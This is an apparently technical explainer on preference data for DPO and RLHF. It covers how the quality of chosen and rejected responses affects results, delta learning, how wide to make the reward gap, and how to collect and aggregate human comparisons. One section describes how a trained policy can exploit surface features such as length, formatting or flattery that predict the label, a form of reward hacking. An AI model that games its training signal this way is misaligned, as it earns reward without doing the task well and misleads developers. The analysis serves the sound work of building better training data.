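$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

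where $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. A response gains weight if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and a smaller $\beta$ magnifies the difference. If a response is three times as common among the chosen ones, its weight triples at $\beta = 1$ and rises ninefold at $\beta = 0.5$.

The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently. This is false when an annotator picks the better of two responses, because if the rejected response is excellent, the chosen one probably is too. The assumption fits better when a developer always takes the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another, without comparing them. Like the coverage theorem, the formula also does not account for generalisation from one response to similar ones.

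If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the policy matches the chosen responses exactly. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and they expect the rejected responses to matter less. Suppose two sets of rejected responses differ only in which bad answers they contain, and those answers almost never appear among the chosen responses. The ratio is close to zero for all these answers, so the two sets produce similar policies.

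To test this, the team collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to sort them into five grades. Before DPO, the model to be trained scored 12.7 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
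| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Changing the rejected response from the hardest ("high") to the easiest ("worst") added only 2.9. On a smaller set of Open Assistant prompts, the same two changes added 5.7 and 1.3 points. GSM8K scores hardly changed in either case.

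Improving the chosen response also widens the gap if the rejected one stays the same, so the two effects can't be separated from the table alone. The team therefore built more datasets that held either chosen quality or the gap steady. With the gap at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, improving the chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score only from 28.4 to 29.2. The paper also reports gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from wider gaps "with chosen quality held constant", but the chosen responses in those wide-gap sets also had higher rewards, by 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the 0.8-point gain is the cleaner estimate of the gap's effect.

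### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues lowered the quality of the UltraFeedback dataset by removing every response from a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by SFT on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. The table shows averages over eight tests.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
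|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT taught the models to imitate responses worse than their own. DPO used the same chosen responses and made both models slightly better. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, after the quality difference, or delta, between the two responses in a pair. They hypothesize that a model can learn from this difference and improve beyond the quality of the chosen response, even when imitating that response would make the model worse.

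A test of the idea used the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response before training.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

No response in these pairs had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also warns of a risk in training on such pairs. The pairs did not indicate how many headings were enough, so the model kept moving in the direction of the difference well past what a reader would want.

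In the larger test, Geng and colleagues tried to match Tülu 3's preference data. Tülu 3's developers had strong models answer 271,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to score the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one, without using a judge to score them.

| Preference data for Tülu 3's SFT model | Average of 11 tests | AlpacaEval 2 |
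|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen answers in the winning pair, averages 57.5 on these tests, about the same as the SFT model, but it scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the SFT model scores 31.2. Some of the improvement in mathematics could therefore come from good chosen answers. The results with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen are stronger evidence for the hypothesis. It scores 66.2% on GSM8K, below the SFT model's 76.0%, yet training the SFT model to prefer its answers over those of an even weaker model raised the SFT model's score to 79.8%.

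Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. They describe each model by an arrow and measure its accuracy by the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the ideal one. Call the cosines $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ for the teacher that supplies the rejected ones. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' arrows, and the useful part of this movement is proportional to

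$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2).$$

This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are less accurate than the student. It shrinks as the student approaches perfection. Any overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors counteracts it. If the errors are unrelated and the vectors have many dimensions, this overlap is usually tiny, so a student that stops training in time will improve.

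### How both results can hold

In this example, three answers to the kettle question get quality scores of 1 point for steel wool, 2 for vinegar without rinsing, and 3 for vinegar followed by rinsing. If the rejected responses come from the reference model, Pan and colleagues' formula gives the last two rows of this table.

| | Steel wool | Vinegar | Vinegar, then rinse | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
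| Reference model and rejected responses | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| Chosen responses | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| After DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| After DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 2.7 |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy matches the distribution of the chosen responses. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ratios 0.4, 1 and 2.5 become 0.16, 1 and 6.25, so the policy shifts further toward the better answers than the chosen responses do. Pan and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ to argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses, but they note that developers commonly set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula would put more than 99.9% of the probability on the best answer. Real training stops long before that point, but the formula doesn't limit the policy to the average quality of the chosen responses.

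The policy can improve even when the chosen responses are worse than its own, because DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a better reference model gives the three answers, scored 1, 2 and 3, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an average of 2.3. The chosen responses come from a weak model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (average 1.7), and the rejected responses come from a weaker one with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (average 1.4). SFT on the chosen responses would pull the policy's average down towards 1.7. DPO at $\beta = 1$ moves the probabilities to about 0.09, 0.28 and 0.63, an average of 2.5, because the best answer is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. A stronger source of chosen responses would improve the policy further. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for that source, the policy's average would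 reach 2.8.

The formula can't account for the bold headings, because responses with 81 headings appear in neither set and it would divide zero by zero. The model must have generalised from "three is better than two" to "more is better". Such extrapolation may explain much of delta learning in practice, but we can't use the formula to tell when to trust it.

The experimental results also differ less than the two conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2. When they compared good and poor chosen responses at a gap of about 3.5, scores differed by 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, 3.0 on MMLU, 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 on GSM8K. Scores for Geng and colleagues' three small-model datasets likewise spanned 20 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 4 on the 11-test average. A developer who cares mainly about how people judge chat replies has more reason to pay for excellent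 chosen responses than one who cares about school mathematics.

Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of chosen responses matters, up to a point. They made pairs from every combination of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and compared the best result for each model used as the source of chosen responses. The gains were smaller when that model was much weaker than the one being trained, and levelled off once the two were about equally strong. Some of Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses may fall below that level. Nobody can check this from the published averages, because one team measured quality with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5.

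### When the pair of models gives the label away

Taking every pair from the same two models has a weakness that neither team's averages reveal. The larger model may differ from the smaller one in habits that have nothing to do with quality. If it uses more bullet points, the policy can learn to prefer bullet points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well one such habit predicts the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses with some surface feature and $p_r$ the share of rejected responses with it. Somebody who saw only that feature could pick out the chosen response with accuracy

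$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Picking the response with bullet points is correct in the 56% of pairs ($0.8 \times 0.7$) where only the chosen response has them. In another 38%, both responses have them or neither does, and a random guess is right half the time. This rule therefore identifies the chosen response in 75% of pairs without considering the quality of the answers.

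Adding more prompts does not help, because the two models' responses keep differing in the same ways. A feature can cause problems even when its overall rate is the same for both models. If the larger model uses more bullet points than the smaller one for advice and fewer for mathematics, the overall rates could be equal while bullet points still predict the label within each subject. The same applies to any other feature that differs between the two models' responses, including flattery.

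When many models generate the responses and a judge evaluates them, a model that uses many bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points tend not to predict which response was chosen. They still do if stronger models generally use more of them or if the judge is biased toward them.

Curci and colleagues tested the prediction on the preference data for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, in which many models wrote the responses and a model judge labeled them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of two fixed models, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. The table gives the average change over seven tests, in percentage points. The last column is for a dataset with nine generators and no judge, in which the stronger generator's response was always marked as chosen.

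| Model trained | Many models, judged | One fixed pair, average of five | Best fixed pair | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 |

The judged data beat the average fixed pair for all four models. For Mistral, however, two of the five fixed pairs matched or beat the judged data, which barely improved that model. On OLMo 2's own SFT model, for which the prompts had been collected, the judged data added 4.80 points over four tests, while the fixed pairs lowered the average by 0.14.

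During training, the fixed pairs looked better than the judged data. Their margins were wider, and their reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy scores the chosen response above the rejected one, was about 27% higher. A developer who watched only these numbers would have picked the worse dataset. The fixed pairs were also sensitive to the learning rate. Rates that suited the judged data could push a model trained on the fixed pairs below its starting scores, so Curci and colleagues searched lower rates for those pairs to make the comparison fair.

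Length and formatting often indicated which response was the chosen one. When Qwen3 4B supplied the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the judged data. The two OLMo 2 model pairs had almost no length difference, so the team looked at the formatting of GSM8K answers. A simple classifier using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and the marker before the final answer, ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another model pair.

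This is strong evidence that a model could easily cheat, but weaker evidence that cheating caused the poor scores. Curci and colleagues considered it impractical to remove the clues from such a varied dataset and retrain, so they tested whether using more generators would help. Data from nine generators beat the average fixed pair for three of the four models trained, but the best fixed pair beat the nine-generator data for Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral. The nine also included generators that were not in the fixed pairs, so variety was not the only change. A tighter comparison, which mixed only the generators from the fixed pairs, changed the average by between −0.04 and +0.39 points. Without a judge, variety seems to help only a little.

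The study also doesn't directly overturn the match with Tülu 3, because none of its runs used Geng and colleagues' starting model or their best pair of generators, and most of the models it trained had already been through full post-training. Curci and colleagues point out that the developers of Olmo 3 used the fixed-pair method and found that it complemented judged data. For now, a developer could reasonably use fixed pairs for part of a dataset, but should be cautious about relying on a single pair of models for all of it.

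### How wide to make the gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 means that the better response wins only 55% of comparisons, so nearly half the labels would favor the worse one. At a gap of 2, the better response wins 88%. This is one reason to avoid pairs that are too close. Human annotators would also take longer to judge close pairs, though a program or a model judge chose the winner in all the experiments on gap size below.

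Across Geng and colleagues' 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the gap between the two responses widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The gaps in both the Tülu 3 data and the group's best small-model data were larger than that, which may be why the two datasets did equally well.

Very wide quality gaps can be worse than moderate ones. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 200 responses to each prompt from the model being trained and scored them with a reward model. As the number of samples grew, the usual pairing of the best response with the worst stopped improving the trained model and often made it worse, even though the chosen responses kept getting better.

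The team then picked seven points on each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. It trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. Rejected responses usually worked best at two standard deviations below the mean, and chosen responses worked best at the maximum or at two standard deviations above the mean. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of 48.18%, about 3 points better than the usual method. Using rejected responses one standard deviation above the mean instead cut the score to 34.63%.

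Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may have an obvious flaw, such as repeating itself or switching languages. The policy can learn to avoid such flaws without learning anything about ordinary mistakes.

Few developers have the compute to generate 200 samples for every prompt, so the team recommends using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as an approximation of two standard deviations below the mean, but if rewards follow a normal distribution, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The shortcut still works, which suggests that the exact position matters less than avoiding the extremes.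 This also fits Pan and colleagues' best result, which came from pairing the best of five responses with the worst.

Discarding all the close pairs would waste a lot of data. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one rating point. They trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels and confirmed that DPO did worse as the gap narrowed. Their method, MixDPO, first trains the model with DPO on the clear pairs, from easiest to hardest, and then with SFT on only the chosen responses from the close pairs. For UltraFeedback they set the threshold at half a rating point, which sent 7,387 pairs to SFT. They report better results than from DPO alone on three tests with a model as judge.

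This makes sense when both responses are good, because the chosen response is still worth imitating even though the label carries little information. If both responses are worse than what the model already writes, SFT would harm the model, as Geng and colleagues saw with their weakened UltraFeedback data. Pang and colleagues started from models that scored poorly and had only been through SFT on a public chat dataset, so most of the chosen responses were probably an improvement. A developer with a stronger model should compare its own answers with the chosen ones before following this advice.

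The value of a pair also depends on the model in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated each pair's influence, meaning how far an update on that pair would also reduce the loss on a separate validation set. For a pair $d$ the estimate is

$$\text{IF}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d),$$

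the dot product of two gradients, one for the validation loss and one for the loss on the pair. It is large when both call for the same change to the parameters. The team sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds and continued DPO on each third separately. The pairs with the least influence made the held-out loss rise. The pairs with the most influence lowered it at first and then raised it, as the model overfitted. Only the middle third gave steady improvement.

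Because $\theta$ appears in both gradients, a pair can help one model and harm another, which a fixed rule about rating gaps cannot capture. The team's faster substitute combines the model's current DPO margin on the pair with the difference between the model's loss on the pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation data. For a 1-billion-parameter model, scoring the 5,000 pairs this way took five minutes instead of ten hours. Training on the pairs it selected, 50% to 64% of the data, raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all the pairs. The study of thirds used only two small models and 300 test pairs, so the exact cut-offs are unlikely to carry over to a larger model. But developers still have a reason to choose pairs again when they change the model, even if the labels stay the same.

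### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking DPO* why a policy can more easily widen the DPO margin by making both responses less likely than by making the chosen one more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
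|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Chosen response more likely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Both responses less likely | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.52 |

The bottom row has the lowest loss, although the policy now generates the chosen response half as often. The chosen response's log-ratio cannot rise above 0.92 in this example, because no probability can exceed 1, but the rejected response's log-ratio can fall without limit as its probability approaches zero. The lost probability moves to other responses, which nobody has judged and which may be worse than either.

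Real responses are long and start with tiny probabilities, so the chosen response's probability can usually rise a lot. The imbalance still appears at the level of individual tokens. DPO pushes the score of each chosen token up and the score of each rejected token down, and as in SFT, both pushes are proportional to $1 - p$ for a token of probability $p$. As training makes chosen tokens more likely and rejected tokens less likely, the push on the chosen tokens weakens and the push on the rejected tokens strengthens. Both responses depend on the same parameters, so a strong push against the rejected response can also lower the probability of the chosen one. Pang and colleagues note that this happens often with close pairs.

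A fall in the chosen response's probability does the most harm when that response is better than what the model would otherwise write. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, only two of the 21 combinations left the model worse than before training. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model supplied the chosen responses, a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model supplied the rejected ones, and the probabilities of both fell. The team suspects that DPO was training the 8-billion-parameter model away from two good answers. When both responses are weaker than the model's own, the same fall may do no harm.

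One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The total upward push on the chosen response is then proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin}) + \alpha$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first term is 0.05 at the start of training and shrinks from there, so the SFT term is at least 20 times as strong. Cho and colleagues warn that such a strong SFT term can pull the policy far from the reference model. In their example, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less hardly changed DPO's behaviour. The right value also depends on whether the software sums the SFT loss over tokens or averages it, since averaging makes the term much weaker for long responses.

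Another method, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With the scores $s_\theta$ from the DPO loss, the margin becomes

$$s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -s_\theta(x,y_w)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy can still make up for the penalty by pushing the rejected response even lower, so the basic imbalance remains.

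Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the policy can gain that way. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture in the example cannot fall below 0.05, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. The bottom row of the table would then have a loss of about 0.69, no better than before training, and the policy could lower the loss substantially only by making the chosen response more likely. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least $1 - \lambda$ of its original probability. This is not guaranteed when many pairs share parameters, so developers should log the average log-probability of the chosen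 responses separately from the margin. If that average falls steadily and the chosen responses are better than the model's own, developers should change the pairs or the loss before the next run.

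## Collecting human comparisons, step by step

In nearly all the experiments on response quality so far, a program or a model judge decided which response won. Human labels take more organising, because the developer has to find annotators, agree with them on what "better" means, and combine several people's answers into one label. Two recent projects published enough detail to follow the whole process. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues bought comparisons from two vendors, who brought in more than 6,400 annotators. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe how a team of 29 professional annotators compared responses in Chinese.

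### Recruiting and testing annotators

The two projects make opposite trade-offs between the number of annotators and how much practice each one gets. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples with three to five judgments each, or an average of 19 to 32 judgments per annotator. Using so many annotators limits the influence of any one person's taste, but gives each of them little practice with the guidelines. The 29 Cheems annotators worked full days and had time to learn the rules thoroughly, but their shared habits affect the whole dataset.

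Difficult material narrows the choice of annotators. NVIDIA's vendors required a relevant degree for the science and mathematics samples, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language used for samples in the 13 other languages. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for reward models that judge responses about images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) went further and hired experts in each of 30 university subjects.

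Qualified people may still compare responses carelessly, so developers also test candidates. For the original HelpSteer, NVIDIA gave annotators a training course and trial assignments, and only those who passed joined the project. A useful trial includes pairs in which the longer or more polished response is wrong, since a careless annotator will tend to pick it.

If candidates pass a screening test by agreeing with the researchers, the project ends up with annotators who think like the researchers. According to lecture slides from Princeton, OpenAI screened the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data but used different, unscreened annotators for evaluation, to get closer to real-world conditions. A developer who does the same can find out whether people outside the selected group also like the model's responses.

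Where annotators live also matters, and the number of countries alone gives little information about this. HelpSteer3-Preference used annotators from 77 countries and regions, but 85% of those who worked on its general samples were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The code annotators were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

### Writing the guidelines

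Two careful annotators may disagree about which response is better if one cares most about accuracy and the other about tone. Guidelines settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the criteria.

OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT's contractors in 2022. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls them one of the first public examples of their kind, and he hosts a recovered copy because the original disappeared. These are the instructions for the final evaluations, as OpenAI noted on the project's page, so they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A team that copies them for training data will reverse the priorities OpenAI used in training. The order matters when, for example, somebody asks how much bleach to add to the vinegar in a kettle, and one response gives a quantity while the other refuses and explains that the mixture releases chlorine gas. An annotator who puts compliance with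 the request first could choose the dangerous answer.

The HelpSteer3 guidelines are much longer. Annotators first flag tasks that nobody should rate, such as those containing private details, asking for medical or legal advice, requesting unsafe content or needing information from after July 2024. They then score each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and finally compare the two. In the comparison, they should prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence, and consider length and complexity only when everything else is equal.

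The guidelines also tie each strength of preference to the helpfulness scores. "Slightly better" means the scores differ by at most one point, "better" by one or two, and "much better" by at least two. Without these definitions, annotators may label the same difference in quality differently.

Worked examples help with cases that a general rule leaves open. In one example from NVIDIA, the question is who won the 2024 European football championship. The first response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the second names England and gets both details right. Annotators should choose the first, even though it contains more errors, because it answers the question correctly.

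Guidelines can also make the labels reflect qualities that the developer's later tests don't measure. Wang and colleagues asked code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these labels picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a test of whether judges can recognise correct answers. A model trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons did so in 66.7%. That is a difference of only five pairs out of 42, but the code-only model also scored lower on the code section of a second test, RM-Bench (65.5% against 68.5%). The team suggests that the tests measure only correctness, while its labels reflect what programmers value in everyday work. A developer who wants code that passes its tests should ask annotators to judge that separately from overall quality.

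### Designing the screen

In Anthropic's early data collection for HH-RLHF, as Lambert describes it, annotators talked with the model and chose between two possible replies at the bottom of the screen. The same window had space for notes and a rating of the whole conversation. Because the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses, this setup risked rewarding flattery.

HelpSteer3 separated the two jobs. Its prompts came from logs of real conversations, and annotators saw a finished conversation followed by two replies from different models. The dataset used 17 models in all for these replies. To keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset, NVIDIA replaced the assistant's earlier replies with new ones from its own pool of models. As a result, a user's message can refer to something that is missing from the new reply. The team checked about a hundred conversations before labelling began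 and found the problem rare.

Lambert considers interface design more art than science, because researchers have not thoroughly studied how small changes affect people's behaviour. He notes, for example, that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly. A collection screen can avoid this by showing the responses only when both are complete. It should also hide the models' names and randomise which response appears first. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so annotators as a group hardly favoured either position.

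Annotators also need a way to reject a bad task. HelpSteer3 let annotators choose "neither response is valid" when both responses were too poor to be worth comparing. Filtering responses before people see them saves more labour, and *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* makes this a separate step between generating the responses and labelling them.

### Choosing the scale

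An annotator can rate responses individually or compare two of them. Ratings depend on how strict each person is, so one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. In a comparison, the same person judges both responses, so their strictness cancels out. But a comparison cannot show whether the winner was excellent or just less bad. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as extra information.

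| Scale | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one response, 1 to 5 | UltraFeedback | Shows when both responses are poor | Equal ratings give no pair |
| Two-way choice | The basic preference pair | Quick, and all that the standard losses need | Treats a close call like a clear win |
| Five points with a tie in the middle | Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena | Nobody has to invent a preference | A tie is an easy way to avoid deciding |
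| Six points without a tie | HelpSteer3-Preference | Records strength and always gives a direction | The direction may be arbitrary in close cases |
| Eight points without a tie | Anthropic's 2022 collection | Finer grades of strength | Annotators must tell four grades apart on each side |
| Thumbs up or down | The Allen Institute for AI's demos | Feedback from people with real requests | No second response to compare with |

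More points are worth collecting only if training uses them. Anthropic recorded eight levels but reduced them to a winner and a loser for its reward model, as other developers have done. Wang and colleagues used a scaled version of the Bradley–Terry loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[m \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $m$ is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. A "much better" pair then pulls on the reward model three times as hard as a "slightly better" one with the same gap in scores.

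If the scale has no tie, annotators need a rule for responses they consider equal. NVIDIA told its annotators to rate the shorter one slightly better. This makes the labels more consistent than guessing would, but it deliberately adds a small preference for brevity to the data. Allowing ties is safer when many responses are nearly identical, as Lambert found when ChatGPT showed him two very similar answers and asked which he preferred.

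Some projects combine rating and comparison. The Cheems annotators first scored every response, then compared only those with equal scores, marking one as better or both as the same. At the end they checked the full ranking against their original scores. A contradiction is a sign that the annotator lost track or changed standards partway through.

Developers also have to decide whether to ask annotators one overall question or several. For each pair, Yasunaga and colleagues asked whether the first response was correct, whether the second was, and which was better. They could then separate pairs in which only one response was right from pairs in which both were right but people preferred one. Separate answers also let the developer change the weight of each criterion later without buying new labels. However, several answers take longer to collect, and a single overall judgment may be enough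 for a poem or a casual chat.

Written reasons also add work for annotators. In the full HelpSteer3 task, they were asked to write 50 to 250 words on each response and another 10 to 50 on the comparison, or between 110 and 550 words per pair. The short reasons were useful for checking the guidelines. About half contained words related to correctness, rising to 62% for science and mathematics. Nearly a third mentioned length or detail, although annotators were supposed to give length little direct weight. Some of those comments may be about missing information rather than length itself, which a developer who sees this pattern in a pilot can check by reading the reasons.

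Users can give a response a thumbs up or down with almost no effort. A single rating does not form a pair, so developers need a method such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains on individual responses marked good or bad. The users who rate responses may also be unusually pleased or annoyed. Products can instead show two responses and ask users to choose, which gives ordinary preference pairs from real requests. Either way, the developer gives up control over who judges and which guidelines they follow.

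### Piloting, contracts and weekly batches

In *Writing great instructions*, the vendor Mercor recommends that whoever writes the guidelines first complete a couple of tasks and write down the steps as they go. It says a few tasks are often enough to expose inconsistencies in the instructions. Researchers and annotators then label the same pairs in a small pilot and discuss the ones they disagree on. Cheems used its checking procedure in other preference projects for more than six months before applying it to the benchmark.

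When a vendor supplies the annotators, much of this happens after the contract has begun. Lambert's example, a fairly small six-week contract, costs about $500,000. In the first weeks, the buyer and the vendor are still narrowing down the goals and the method, so the buyer usually discards a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The annotators are also new to the task, and a revised rule can make last week's labels inconsistent with this week's. For instance, if the new guidelines put accuracy above tone, a pair labelled under the old ones may now have the wrong response marked as better.

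The buyer can salvage more data if every record includes the annotator, the date and the guideline version. When the guidelines change, the buyer can keep the labels that the revision didn't affect and have annotators judge the others again. The training code also has to be ready before the first delivery. Otherwise the buyer cannot tell the vendor what is wrong with a batch until several more have arrived.

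Vendors book specialists in mathematics and code weeks ahead, so a developer may not be able to postpone collection to wait for a model that produces better responses. New customers with small budgets can struggle to get data quickly, because vendors favour large accounts and well-known customers. Lambert adds that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action, and that standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. He thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model.

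The number of labels a budget covers depends mostly on how long each one takes. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues needed a few seconds to compare two video clips. A Cheems annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons in a day of eight active hours, or one every 12 minutes. Yasunaga and colleagues paid their experts $250 an hour. At that rate, a 12-minute judgment costs $50 and three independent judgments per item cost $150, so $500,000 would cover about 3,300 items, not counting the vendor's fee or discarded batches. The same budget would cover many more items with simpler tasks and lower pay.

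### Turning several judgments into one label

For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people judged each pair independently. A negative score meant that the first response was better and a positive score that the second was, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues turned these scores into a label as follows:

1. Discard the sample if anyone chose "neither response is valid".
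2. Keep the three scores that agree most closely.
3. Discard the sample if those three still differ by more than 2 points.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

Suppose four annotators score a pair of responses −2, −2, −1 and +2. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, so the +2 is dropped. The remaining scores differ by at most 1 point and average −1.67, which rounds to −2, meaning the first response is better. Averaging all four scores would have given −0.75, which rounds to −1, meaning the first response is only "slightly better".

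Now suppose that the annotator who answered −1 had not taken part. The scores would be −2, −2 and +2, with no other score to use in place of the +2. Because they span 4 points, the whole sample would be discarded. One extra judgment can therefore determine whether a sample is kept without the dissenting score or discarded because of it.

The final score is zero only when the three remaining annotators disagree about which response is better. Scores with opposite signs can pass the third step only if all of them are −1 or +1, and the average of any such mix of three rounds to 0. The team published these samples but left them out of reward-model training. So for every pair used in training, three annotators agreed on the better response. Two others may have preferred the other response, since scores of −2, −2, −2, +2 and +2 still give −2.

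This rule handles true ties badly. If two responses are equally good and each annotator picks −1 or +1 at random, three annotators will all agree 25% of the time and produce a false preference. With four annotators, at least three agree 63% of the time. With five, at least three always agree, so the rule never returns a tie. A developer who collects more judgments should require a clear majority of all of them instead of keeping the best three.

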